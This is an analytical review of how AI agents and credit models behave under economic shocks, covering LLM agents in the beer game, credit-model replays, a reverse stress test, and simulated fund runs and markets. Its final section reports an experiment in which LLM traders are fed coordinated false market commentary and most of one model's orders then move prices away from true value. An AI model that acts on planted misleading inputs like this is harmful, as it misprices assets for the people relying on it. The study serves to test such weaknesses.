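| Student teams, mean | 3,207 | | |
| Student teams, median | 1,735 | | |

Long and colleagues report that agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with people. That figure uses the mean of 11 human teams, and four teams with costs above $4,700 account for most of it. The median team had lower costs than the average unaided run of GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick. The Qwen result is more robust, since only one team beat its average of $728. It is unclear which Qwen model achieved this, because it is listed as Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in the table of 20-week results.

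The researchers left out a twelfth team with costs of $208,920. Including it would raise the human mean to about $20,000 but the median only to about $1,880. Someone on that team may have mistyped an order or stopped taking the game seriously. In a real firm, a supplier would probably have phoned to ask about the order.

Another reason for caution is that an LLM's training data probably covers this test, including advice on how to play. The agents' instructions name the beer game, and the jump in demand from four cases to eight is the textbook version. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) uses a less familiar and harsher version in which demand jumps from 100 units to 400 in the second week. A single LLM agent runs one firm and the others follow fixed formulas, so a tester can tell the agent's mistakes from those of its partners.

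### Variation between runs

A company that lets an AI agent place its orders needs to know how bad the worst outcome could be. Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model with the same demand and instructions. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. Llama 4 Maverick averaged $4,026, with a worst run of $8,912, and the Qwen model averaged $1,585, with a worst run of $2,847.

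Seven student teams played for 25 weeks, and three of them did worse than the worst of these 90 AI runs, including one team at almost $80,000 that the researchers again excluded. But a distributor might use the same agent for 600 products, and if one run in 30 goes badly, about 20 products would be affected at any time.

Long and colleagues call the growth of this variation the "agent bullwhip". They measure how much a firm's order in a given week varies across runs, and count an agent bullwhip when

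variance of this firm's order across runs ÷ variance of its customer's order across runs > 1

Variation also grew from week to week within the same firm, because an odd order in week 5 changes the stock that the agent uses to decide its order in week 8. The variation persisted when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents were causing it.

The researchers also proved a result for a simplified chain in which orders can be negative. Let θ be the number of weeks of expected demand that a firm wants to cover and λ the weight it gives to the newest order when updating its forecast. At each step up the chain, the variance grows by a factor of at least:

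1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, the factor is 2.6. If each of the four firms also adds the same amount of its own randomness, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 28 times that of the retailer's.

To reduce the variation, Long and colleagues asked the models for each decision 10 or 100 times and took the most common answer, but the variation remained. They conclude that the models lacked a stable ordering policy and made systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders. Taking the most common answer does not correct such errors, because they recur across answers.

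The spending cap worked better. In the 25-week game it cut the Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. But the researchers set it at twice total customer demand, which nobody knows in advance in a real shock. A cap set at twice the old demand of four cases a week would allow 200 cases, barely enough for the 184 that customers want in this game. If demand had tripled, customers would have wanted 268 cases and that cap would have caused a shortage.

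Extra training gave the best results. The researchers had the Qwen model play many simulated games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than in comparable games. Its average cost fell to $952 and its worst to $1,353. The training games used random demand, mostly averaging between five and 20 cases a week. The test's jump to eight was within that range, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle a shock larger than any in training.

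It also required cost data from all four firms. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on only that firm's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent food companies have commercial reasons to keep their costs private, so they may be limited to training separate models.

### Sharing information

Telling every agent what customers were currently buying lowered costs for all the models in the table, by 7% to 38%. A five-week history with an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Data on stock levels helped little and often made the swings larger.

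Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, reached a different conclusion about stock levels. They used DeepSeek and GPT models in a game where customer demand varied randomly between zero and eight cases, and ran each set-up 32 times, with 20 game weeks per run. Sharing data on stock and unfilled orders reduced the average variance of orders in all four set-ups where every firm used the same model. With GPT-5, it fell from 31 to 14. The two experiments used different models and measured different outcomes, and only Long and colleagues included a sudden, lasting rise in demand. A company planning for shocks should test data sharing under the kind of shock it expects, because a benefit found in steady conditions may not hold during a shock.

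Jiang and colleagues also compared their agents with people at two universities. Without shared data, the median variance of orders was similar, at 20 and 31 for the two groups of people and between 12 and 23 for the models. But the average variance was much higher for people (8,434 and 1,148) than for the models (58 or less), because a few people placed enormous orders.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine published experiments on business decisions, using LLMs in place of the human subjects. The models usually reproduced the direction of an effect but often missed the spread and the extremes of human behaviour. A stress test that simulates panic buying with LLM shoppers might therefore include too few extreme hoarders.

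### What a four-firm game leaves out

The game's shock is a rise in demand, and its factory can always brew more. It leaves out shocks that limit supply, such as a closed strait or a failed harvest, when no ordering policy can satisfy everyone. It also leaves out attacks on a distributor's software supplier. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a set of inventory tests for LLM agents, adds a little flexibility by offering a second, faster supplier in some tasks. Its scoring includes how often a firm runs out of stock as well as its costs.

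In the beer game, an agent that responds to a shortage by ordering far too much incurs only a modest penalty, because beer keeps and holding an unsold case costs just $0.50 a week. With fresh food such as milk, which would be worthless after a week or two, the same over-ordering would waste supplies that another shop needed.

Each firm in the game also has a single customer, so it never has to divide scarce stock between customers. If a wholesaler has 100 cases and two shops each order 80, dividing the stock in proportion to orders gives each shop 50. A shop that doubles its order to 160 gets 67 and leaves the other with 33, so both soon learn to exaggerate their orders. *ShortageSim* (2025), an LLM simulation of drug shortages built on US regulators' shortage lists, reproduces hoarding so that policymakers can test responses to it. A similar simulation of food would need rules for rationing,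 including whether a hospital or a school comes before a supermarket.

The beer game also leaves out prices. In a real shortage, prices rise unless a government or retailer holds them down, and both outcomes change what people buy. When sorghum doubles in price, poor families buy less of it, and a demand model records a fall in demand. The lapse in US food benefits in November 2025 would probably have looked similar in sales data from shops in poor areas. In the beer game, every customer can pay, and an unfilled order waits at a cost of $1 a week. An agent trained to minimise that cost is not penalised for failing to supply people who need food but cannot afford it, because they never place an order.

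## Bank surveys and tests on past data: credit models

Credit models are easier to check than hunger forecasts, because a borrower eventually repays a loan or doesn't. In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their machine-learning models. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reported the answers of 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of the 26 (about 35%) said their models had performed worse.

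Bholat and colleagues attributed this to large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays, and noted that banks had to recalibrate traditional models too. The survey is weak evidence about credit models because it covered every use of machine learning, from fraud detection to customer service, and recorded only whether an effect was large or small. The figure was probably too low for credit models, because few loans default within five months of a shock. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) concluded that banks needed to monitor their models more continuously. But banks monitor credit models by comparing predicted defaults with actual defaults, which were misleading in 2020.

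### Payment holidays and misleading default data

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 30 of 1,000 borrowers will default in a year, and 100 of them then lose their jobs in a recession. Without help, 60 of those 100 would default, along with 20 of the other 900. Payment holidays and state support reduce the 60 to 10, so the lender records 30 defaults. The forecast was right only because this help happened to offset the effect of the recession. If the lender refits the model to that year's records, the new version will estimate a 10% risk of default after job loss, when the risk without help is 60%.

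The 50 defaults could be missing for two reasons. A payment holiday may only postpone a default until the holiday ends, in which case the record is wrong. Wage support can prevent a default altogether. The record is then right, but it comes from a recession with wage support, so it is a poor guide to a recession without it.

US lenders noticed the problem within weeks. The federal stimulus package let borrowers defer payments without being reported late to the credit bureaus. *Lenders Are Having Trouble Figuring Out Who is Creditworthy Today* (Renton, 2020) calls the result a "credit blind spot". Lenders tightened their criteria, and new personal loans fell from 226,000 in a week in March to 79,000 in a week in May. Experian's *4 Steps to Avoid Lending FOMO for Fintechs and FIs* also warns that payment holidays made people's payment history less predictive. Experian sells the extra data it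 recommends as a remedy, but its warning is plausible.

In other records the same payment holidays made defaults look too common. *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (Kündig and Sigrist, 2024) used loans from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys mortgages from lenders, and counted any loan 90 days behind as a default. These defaults jumped in 2020, probably because many borrowers on agreed payment holidays still counted as behind. Models refitted after the jump predicted that extreme losses in 2021 would be very high. A lender therefore needs to know how its data recorded payment holidays to tell whether a model will predict too many defaults or too few.

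Stricter lending can also make default records misleading. After the 2008 crisis, US lenders accepted only the stronger applicants among people with low credit scores. The recorded default rate for low-score borrowers fell, even though the weak economy had made a given borrower with a low score more likely to default, according to *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025). A model fitted to those records without enough detail about the borrowers would have underestimated the risk of lending to other people with low scores.

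### How a replay works

In a replay, the tester picks a date before a past shock and fits a model only to data a lender could have had by that date. The tester then runs the model, unchanged, on loans from the shock and compares its predictions with what happened.

Credit models have to be trained on old data because it takes time to learn whether borrowers default. *Credit Scores* (2024), for example, predicts defaults for the second quarter of 2008 with a model trained on the second quarter of 2006. Even a lender that refits its model every quarter would therefore enter a crisis with a model trained on data from the boom.

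Testers usually start by measuring how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. They use the AUC (area under the curve), as the Afghan poverty study did. Here it is how often the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. A model that ranks borrowers well may still be poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 5% of the borrowers given a 5% chance of default do default. Good ranking is enough for a lender that only refuses the riskiest fifth of applicants, but a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities also needs good calibration.

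In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 134,804 loans made in 2013 through LendingClub, a US online lender, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models' ranking of loans by risk stayed within the limit the researchers had set in advance, a drop in AUC of less than 0.02, but the predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes.

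Multiplying every borrower's odds of default by the same factor removed most of the mismatch. For example, a factor of about 1.6 raises a borrower's probability of default from 15.6% to 23.3%. This correction doesn't change how borrowers rank by risk. It relied on the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had when making the loans.

To test whether the ranking had held because little had changed, Shoeibi and colleagues trained a second set of models on 2016 loans. These did hardly better than the 2013 models on the same held-out 2016 loans, which suggests that the 2013 models had missed little. The researchers then altered 1.5%, 4.6% and 9.2% of outcomes in three versions of the data, using a rule based on borrowers' debts and credit scores, to see how large a change their checks would detect. The checks detected only the larger changes, so they could have missed a subtler shift between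 2013 and 2016. The US was also not in recession in 2016, so the stable ranking is little evidence of what would happen in a crisis.

A replay should also compare approvals by group, because a large change in a small group's approval rate can barely affect the overall rate. If restaurant workers make up 5% of applicants and their approval rate drops from 80% to 40% while everyone else's stays at 80%, the overall rate falls only to 78%.

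### A Chinese lender after a credit squeeze

*How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?* (Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses unusually detailed data on a sudden shock. The data cover about 344,000 personal loans that an anonymous Chinese online lender made between May and September 2017, with repayments up to October 2018. On 17 November 2017, China's central bank published draft rules that restricted the funding of such lenders. Borrowers who had relied on renewing their loans suddenly could no longer do so, and the lender's default rate rose by 3 percentage points by the end of December. It took about a year to return to its earlier level.

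The researchers compared three ways of predicting default. The first was the lender's own machine-learning score, which used 20 variables chosen from 300, including phone use and online shopping. The second was a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, using only the card and account data a bank would have. The third was another logistic regression using all 20 variables. Over the whole sample, their AUCs were 0.639, 0.594 and 0.607 respectively, where guessing would score 0.5.

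Before the shock, the score and the 20-variable formula did not differ significantly in how well they ranked. All three methods ranked less well afterwards, but the score declined less and became better than the others. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that machine learning captured non-linear relationships that mattered more under stress. This is possible, but they did not test it directly, and they acknowledge that the lender's staff may have used their own experience to choose variables and weights.

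For the main comparison, the researchers fitted both formulas to the same loans they tested them on, so it is not a strict replay and should have favoured the formulas. In a stricter check, they fitted the formulas to 10,000 customers from 2015 and 2016 and applied them to the 2017 loans. The score then outperformed the formulas in normal times too, and its lead again widened after the shock.

This is the best evidence that a learned credit model can hold up better than a conventional one in a shock, but it comes from one lender and a brief squeeze on credit, not a recession. The lender had also made every loan in the test before the shock, so the results show how well the models predicted which existing borrowers would default, not how well they would have chosen among people applying in December. For new applicants, the lender raised the minimum score it would accept rather than relying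 on the score alone.

### Replays across 2008 and the pandemic

In newer replays, machine learning has a smaller advantage, and sometimes none. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, trained models on mortgages issued up to 2005 and tested them on mortgages from 2007 to 2009. The loans came from Fannie Mae, another US company that buys mortgages. One year after each loan was issued, the models predicted whether it would fall 90 days behind in the following two years. This happened to 1.3% of loans issued in 2004 and 9.8% of those issued in 2007.

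Every version used boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. The simpler version received summaries of each borrower's payment history, and the other also received features that a neural network had learned from the same history. In the crisis, the learned features helped or hurt depending on the random seed, as one would expect from an underspecified model. The simpler version was also unstable at first, with an AUC that varied by 0.014 between seeds. Adding more kinds of payment data, such as how far a borrower had fallen behind schedule, raised its AUC by 0.016 and cut the variation to 0.001, a more reliable improvement than the learned features gave.

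Tan also added unemployment and house prices to the model as ordinary inputs. This made the crisis predictions slightly worse, probably because decision trees cannot extrapolate. The training data covered unemployment of 4.4% to 5.6%, so a tree would treat 10% the same as 5.6%. Tan then used the same two series to change how the neural network weighed each borrower's history, for instance how quickly it discounted old arrears. This raised the AUC by 0.015 to 0.021, and by 0.006 to 0.013 in a repeat on Freddie Mac loans.

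The improvement only partly carried over to the next crisis. On Fannie Mae loans from 2020 and 2021, it was a quarter to a third as large as before. On Freddie Mac loans, it remained in only one of the two comparisons. Payment holidays had distorted the pandemic outcomes, so some of the decline may be due to the data rather than the method.

Kündig and Sigrist covered both crises by refitting their models every year and testing them on each year from 2008 to 2022. Their data included about 539,000 mortgages. They added a term for risk shared by nearby borrowers, since local layoffs or falling house prices can cause many people in one area to default together. Boosted trees with this term beat linear models overall. The gain on individual loans was small, but for the whole portfolio the average predicted loss was almost $1 billion closer to the actual loss around the start and end of the 2008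 crisis. In 2020, however, all the models suddenly became less accurate, despite the yearly refits.

A simpler model can also match boosted trees. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) extended logistic regression to use the whole course of a borrower's past credit. On later loans, the extended model ranked borrowers at least as well as XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, and its AUC was 0.008 higher than ordinary logistic regression's. *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, found that logistic regression, boosted trees, random forests and neural networks all lost accuracy if the lender did not update them.

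Models are easiest to update when they predict a market price. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) retrained models on a moving six-month window to predict the extra interest that Chinese companies pay on their bonds. The models beat a traditional rating model throughout 2020 to 2022. That result supports frequent retraining, but it can't show how the models would have performed without it. Also, few consumer lenders learn about defaults as quickly as investors learn about prices.

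Some car lenders have internal cut-offs that send nearly identical applicants either to automatic approval or to a human underwriter. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2026) used these cut-offs to compare loans from before and after the start of the pandemic. Loans approved automatically came to default more often than loans that a person had reviewed, and the gap was largest for high-risk borrowers. Lenders that relied entirely on automation also did worse than those that combined it with human review. Automatic approval can rest on rules written by people, so this is evidence about removing human review, not about learned models specifically. It does suggest that human reviewers can help in a shock when they have a manageable share of cases, which staff at California's benefit agency did not.

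### The collapse of online small-business lending

In March 2020, online lenders cut lending to small US businesses sharply. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2021), in *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, studied a platform that passes applications to dozens of such lenders. Applications doubled compared with March 2019, and the applicants' credit scores did not fall. But the chance that a comparable applicant received an offer dropped from 48.2% to 14.4% during the month. In the last week of March, the number of funded loans was 80.3% below its February level.

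A typical lender kept making offers at its February level, on nearly the same terms, and then stopped altogether. The chance of an offer fell about as much for strong applicants as for weak ones. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that lenders started turning people down because of their model scores. If scoring had driven the collapse, lenders should have raised their prices and shifted towards safer borrowers.

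In the November 2022 version of the paper, Ben-David and colleagues attributed the drop in online lending mainly to funding problems. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow from banks and investors against loans they have already made. When those loans lose value, the lenders can lose this funding within days. Lenders with the riskiest borrowers stopped lending first. More cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants whom less cautious lenders had turned down, which is hard to explain if the applicants were the problem.

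The published version draws a different conclusion from the same events. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) argue that lenders kept using their old models without adjusting them for the pandemic, then stopped lending when they realised the models were unreliable. In the abstract of the retitled working paper, Ben-David and colleagues call the risk of miscalibrated models only the "likely" cause.

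The evidence in the earlier version seems compatible with both explanations. A lender would stop lending abruptly if its credit line closed or if its managers switched off a model they no longer trusted. Lenders with the riskiest borrowers would probably lose their funding first, and they also had the most reason to doubt their models. Banks kept lending, and they had both deposits and personal knowledge of their customers. Separating the two causes would require data on the lenders' cash positions or internal decisions, but the platform recorded applications, offers and terms. The earlier case that lenders lost their funding is still strong, because prices of assets tied to online lending collapsed that month. At most, the models failed indirectly, because managers had no reason to trust them in new conditions.

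A replay would have missed this failure under either explanation. It measures how accurately a model scores borrowers, but these borrowers went without credit because whole lenders withdrew. A test of a lender that relies on a model should therefore also cover who can switch the model off and how the lender would then decide on applications.

### A reverse stress test on a small scoring model

Replaying past data tests a model only against shocks that have happened, while a reverse stress test can be used to look for the smallest shock that would make the model fail.

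A hypothetical lender has 10,000 borrowers. Using what they declared when they applied, its model puts 6,000 in a safe band, with a 1% chance of default, and 4,000 in a risky band, with a 6% chance. It predicts 300 defaults, a rate of 3%. The model has no data on later job losses or pay cuts, so these don't change its prediction. The lender decides that the model has failed if actual defaults exceed the prediction by more than half, a rate above 4.5%.

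The tester now needs an assumption about how borrowers respond to a shock. Suppose 22% of unemployed borrowers default, compared with 2% of those in work, and that each 1% fall in the income of those in work adds 0.1 percentage points to their default rate. Then:

default rate = unemployment × 22% + (1 − unemployment) × (2% + 0.1% × percentage fall in income)

At 5% unemployment with no fall in income, this gives 3%, which matches the model. The table gives the default rate for other combinations.

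| Unemployment | No fall in income | 4% fall | 8% fall | 12% fall | 16% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.00% | 3.38% | 3.76% | 4.14% | 4.52% |
| 7% | 3.40% | 3.77% | 4.14% | 4.52% | 4.89% |
| 9% | 3.80% | 4.16% | 4.53% | 4.89% | 5.26% |
| 11% | 4.20% | 4.56% | 4.91% | 5.27% | 5.62% |
| 13% | 4.60% | 4.95% | 5.30% | 5.64% | 5.99% |

Several combinations breach the limit, and choosing the smallest requires a common scale for unemployment and income. If the tester treats a five-point rise in unemployment as equal to a 10% fall in income, one reasonable measure is:

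size of shock = √((rise in unemployment ÷ 5)² + (percentage fall in income ÷ 10)²)

The smallest breach in the table (size 1.13) combines 9% unemployment with an 8% fall in income. To cause a breach alone, unemployment would have to reach 12.5%, or income would have to fall by almost 16%. Each part of the combined shock is only about half as large as it would have to be on its own, so a lender that tested the two separately would think its model much safer than it is.

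The answer depends heavily on the assumed default rates. If savings ran out and 32% of unemployed borrowers defaulted instead of 22%, an unemployment rate of 8.3% would be enough on its own to breach the limit. These assumptions usually come from past downturns, so the tester should vary them as well as the shock. Defaults also rise much less in this invented example than in Tan's mortgage data, where they rose sevenfold and unemployment reached 10%.

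The same search can also cover which borrowers are affected. At the limit there are 450 defaults instead of 300. If defaults rise by half in both bands, the model's AUC stays at 0.71, and the lender can repair the model by scaling up its probabilities. But if all 150 extra defaults come from the safe band, for instance because it contains many restaurant managers with good records, the AUC falls to 0.57. Scaling up would then predict default rates of 1.5% for the safe band and 9% for the other, when the true rates are 3.5% and 6%. The lender would undercharge borrowers in the safe band and overcharge or refuse the rest.

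### Missing borrowers and unprecedented shocks

A replay relies on loan records, which contain no outcomes for people the lender refused. It can find some of a new model's wrongful refusals, because the records include whether people approved by the old model repaid or defaulted. But it can't show whether a wider group of applicants would have repaid, and it misses creditworthy people whom both models refuse.

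The UK's pandemic loans might fill part of this gap. Under the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, the government guaranteed the whole loan and lenders did not assess creditworthiness, according to Bholat and colleagues. Businesses applied more than 1.6 million times between March and October 2020. Some of them would have failed an ordinary credit check, and their repayments could show how often such a check wrongly rejects a borrower. The estimate would be rough, because a full guarantee gives lenders less reason to pursue repayment.

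Lenders could collect cleaner data by approving a small random sample of the applicants they would otherwise refuse. If a lender lent £500 each to 400 such people and a fifth of them defaulted and repaid nothing, it would lose £40,000 and could estimate the group's default rate to within about four percentage points. A lender that did this every year would have recent evidence about people outside its usual customers when a shock changed who applied.

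Shocks without precedent are harder to test with past data. The 2008 records cover a fall in house prices, and the 2020 records cover lockdowns with payment holidays and wage support. Neither includes a deep recession in which a government could not afford to help. A tester can remove the support from the 2020 data by changing some repayments into defaults, but the result then depends on someone's judgement about which borrowers would have defaulted.

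A replay of past data also keeps other lenders' behaviour as it was. In China, many borrowers defaulted because lenders stopped renewing credit at the same time. Defaults would probably have been higher if more lenders had used similar models and withdrawn together, but a replay of one lender's loans cannot show how much higher.

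## Experiments: AI agents in simulated markets and funds

Researchers can study herding by putting several AI agents into a simulated market or fund, where each agent's decisions affect the others, unlike in a replay. Because the researchers set the asset's true value, they can measure how far the price strays from it. They can also repeat a shock with one condition changed. But they have to invent the market's rules, and the results can depend heavily on those rules.

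### A run on a mutual fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, used AI agents as investors in an imaginary mutual fund. Fifty investors hold one share each. Twenty of them always stay, and the other 30 decide at the same time whether to redeem (take their money out now) or stay. Anyone who redeems receives 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because few buyers are available at short notice, and the investors who stay bear the loss. The remaining assets then earn a return that depends on the strength of the economy, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. If W other investors redeem:

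payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

The table gives this payoff for three values of θ. Redeeming always pays 1.

| θ | Nobody else redeems | 10 others redeem | 20 others redeem | All 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

Redeeming pays better below θ = 0.5, and staying pays better above about 0.76, whatever the other investors do. Between those values, the best choice depends on what the others do. At θ = 0.60, an investor does better by staying if fewer than 20 others redeem, and by redeeming if more than 20 do. A full run and no run are both stable outcomes, although everyone does better without a run. Bank runs and attacks on currencies have the same structure.

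### Why Q-learning investors redeemed too often

One group of investors used Q-learning, a method by which an algorithm learns the value of each action from repeated trial and error. According to Anand and colleagues, algorithmic traders already use it widely. Each investor keeps an estimate of what redeeming and staying are worth at each level of θ, and after every round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

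new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × payoff

The investors began by choosing at random and gradually settled on whichever action had the higher estimate. The researchers did 25 training runs of 500,000 rounds each.

When the return was certain, all 30 investors learned to redeem if θ was below about 0.56 and to stay if it was higher. Above that value, staying becomes more profitable than redeeming for an investor who expects all the others to decide by coin toss, which is roughly how they behaved early in training. Redemptions were unnecessary only in the narrow range between 0.50 and 0.56.

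The researchers then added default risk. The fund now doubled the investors' money with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing to those who stayed. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should have behaved the same way. But the Q-learning investors kept redeeming at values of θ up to roughly 0.85, well into the range where staying is better even if everyone else leaves.

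Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. If θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 1.60 on average. Each default multiplies an investor's estimate of that payoff by 0.9, so five in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1. The chance of five defaults in a row is only about one in 3,000, but training is long enough that such a streak is likely to occur at some point. The investor then redeems and no longer finds out what staying would have paid. Random trials could correct the estimate, but they become rare late in training. A default also affects everyone who stayed in that round, so investors tend to become pessimistic together, and each one that leaves lowers the payoff for the rest.

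Smaller losses reduced needless redemptions. When the fund paid 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the value of θ at which investors began to stay fell by about 0.2. Slower learning only delayed the needless redemptions. In a harsher version, all 50 investors could leave and the fund could run out of money, so redeeming was risky too. In that version, investors redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.95.

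At θ = 0.80, the simulated investors first learned to stay invested, then later drifted back to redeeming. A trading system that keeps learning in use could therefore pass a stress test in March and fail the same test in September, even if nobody had changed it. The agents were very simple, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it would happen in a commercial system.

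### Why LLM investors split

The researchers also sent a description of the game to DeepSeek's R1, an LLM, in 30 separate but identical requests, one for each investor. They set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. These investors had no history of losses to learn from. Default risk made almost no difference to them because they compared average payoffs.

They agreed when θ was very low or very high, but split in the range where both outcomes are possible. Their arithmetic was sound. At θ = 0.60, for example, they worked out that staying stops being worthwhile once 20 others redeem. They disagreed about what the other investors would do. Some expected everyone to choose the best outcome for the group, so they stayed. Others redeemed because they expected a retreat to safety, gave each of the other investors even odds of leaving, or guarded against the worst case. Tiny numerical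 differences between requests were apparently enough to make the same model reason differently.

At θ = 0.55, every investor receives 1.10 if nobody redeems. If 15 redeem, they receive 1 each and those who stay receive about 0.98, so everyone is worse off than if all had stayed. Testing only one investor would not have revealed this problem, because a lone LLM investor chose almost perfectly.

To identify the investors' beliefs, Anand and colleagues had another LLM sort R1's written reasoning into categories. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so the evidence for the split is stronger than the evidence for its explanation.

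### How private signals brought them together

In another version, each LLM investor received its own reading of θ, off by up to 0.05, instead of the true value. This gave the investors a way to predict one another, even though less accurate information might be expected to cause more disagreement. An investor with a reading of 0.57 can infer that the others have readings close to its own, some higher and some lower.

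In theory, there is then a single cutoff below which every investor should redeem and above which every investor should stay. An investor whose reading is exactly at the cutoff cannot tell where it ranks among the 30, so it should treat every number of other redeemers from 0 to 29 as equally likely. Setting the average payoff from staying across those 30 cases equal to 1 gives a cutoff of about 0.57.

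All 30 LLM investors adopted a cutoff rule. In one round at θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, this time because their readings differed. Private readings thus made redemptions predictable but did not prevent them. Q-learning investors with noisy readings redeemed more often than theory predicts, though the differences between their readings kept them from all redeeming at once.

The benefit for LLMs may not extend far beyond the experiment. The prompt gave the payoff formula and the exact range of the errors, and the name of the branch of game theory that deals with this problem appeared in some of the models' reasoning. Anand and colleagues also tried a plain-language prompt without formulas, but only in the version without private signals. They expect more disagreement if investors are not told how the signals work, as real investors rarely are. Wording also affected redemptions, as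 fewer LLM investors redeemed when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investment.

Making the fund's assets easier to sell, a conventional remedy, reduced needless redemptions by LLM investors about as much as theory predicts. It had little effect on Q-learning investors who faced default risk and had precise signals, because they redeemed at almost every level of θ anyway. Anand and colleagues therefore want supervisors to collect data on the types of AI that investors use.

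### How errors add up across models

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when trading agents share the same errors. They split each agent's trade into a response to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. The remainder may be a sensible reaction to a price trend rather than a mistake. But if many agents' remainders are in the same direction, they can push the price away from the asset's true value.

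Suppose the remainder has variance σ² for each of N models, and the average correlation between two models is ρ. The variance of their average remainder is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ² on average, divided by N²:

Var = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N²

Rearranging gives:

Var = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, so the variance has a floor of ρσ². Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

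| Number of models | Variance if independent | Variance at the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 7 | 0.0030 | 0.0116 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Two independent models would therefore be almost as good as a hundred of these. People who all use one model would probably be even worse off. If thousands of small investors consulted the same chatbot and ρ were 0.9, the floor would be 0.019, so averaging would remove only a tenth of the variance.

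To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs (an appendix lists eight) 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, trends, volatility and analysts' views. The resulting 0.48 probably overstates shared error, for two reasons. They averaged five answers per scenario, which removes much of the randomness that would make single decisions differ. They also removed only the models' response to the price gap, so if every model reasonably bought because an analyst's view was favourable, that counted towards the correlation.

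Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests were more strongly correlated, while having the same developer made no significant difference. If this is right, a bank cannot diversify much by buying from several suppliers. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the result is less certain than its reported significance suggests.

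Rising correlation alone also doesn't establish the title's claim that better models can create riskier systems, because the floor depends on both ρ and σ². If ρ doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 while better reasoning cut σ² from 0.030 to 0.012, the floor would fall from 0.009 to about 0.007. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects compete, but report only how correlation changes with ability.

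### Accurate signals and false commentary

Ross and colleagues then let LLMs trade a single asset for 100 rounds alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Every LLM trader saw recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a roughly accurate estimate of the true value. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it.

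When the information was accurate, the price followed the true value more closely as LLMs replaced random traders, so agents that act alike can stabilise a market if what they all believe is true. In markets with only LLM traders, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for a small Gemini model, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet had the highest general ability score but traded most cautiously, so it corrected wrong prices more slowly.

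In the next experiment, every trader also received eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version, the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions, and the LLMs still kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, a trader who believed this would have valued the asset at no more than 96 and sold it at 100, below its true value.

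In markets with only LLM traders, the false commentary raised the average gap to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Every LLM order had moved the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but with false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did, so most of Sonnet's orders moved the price away from the true value.

Belief in the commentary may not be enough to explain so large an error. A price that stayed at 100 would have been wrong by 10 on average, and one that settled at the commentary's lower value would have been wrong by about 20 to 30. Unless the random traders did much better than a constant price of 100, the LLMs must have pushed the price well below the level the commentary implied.

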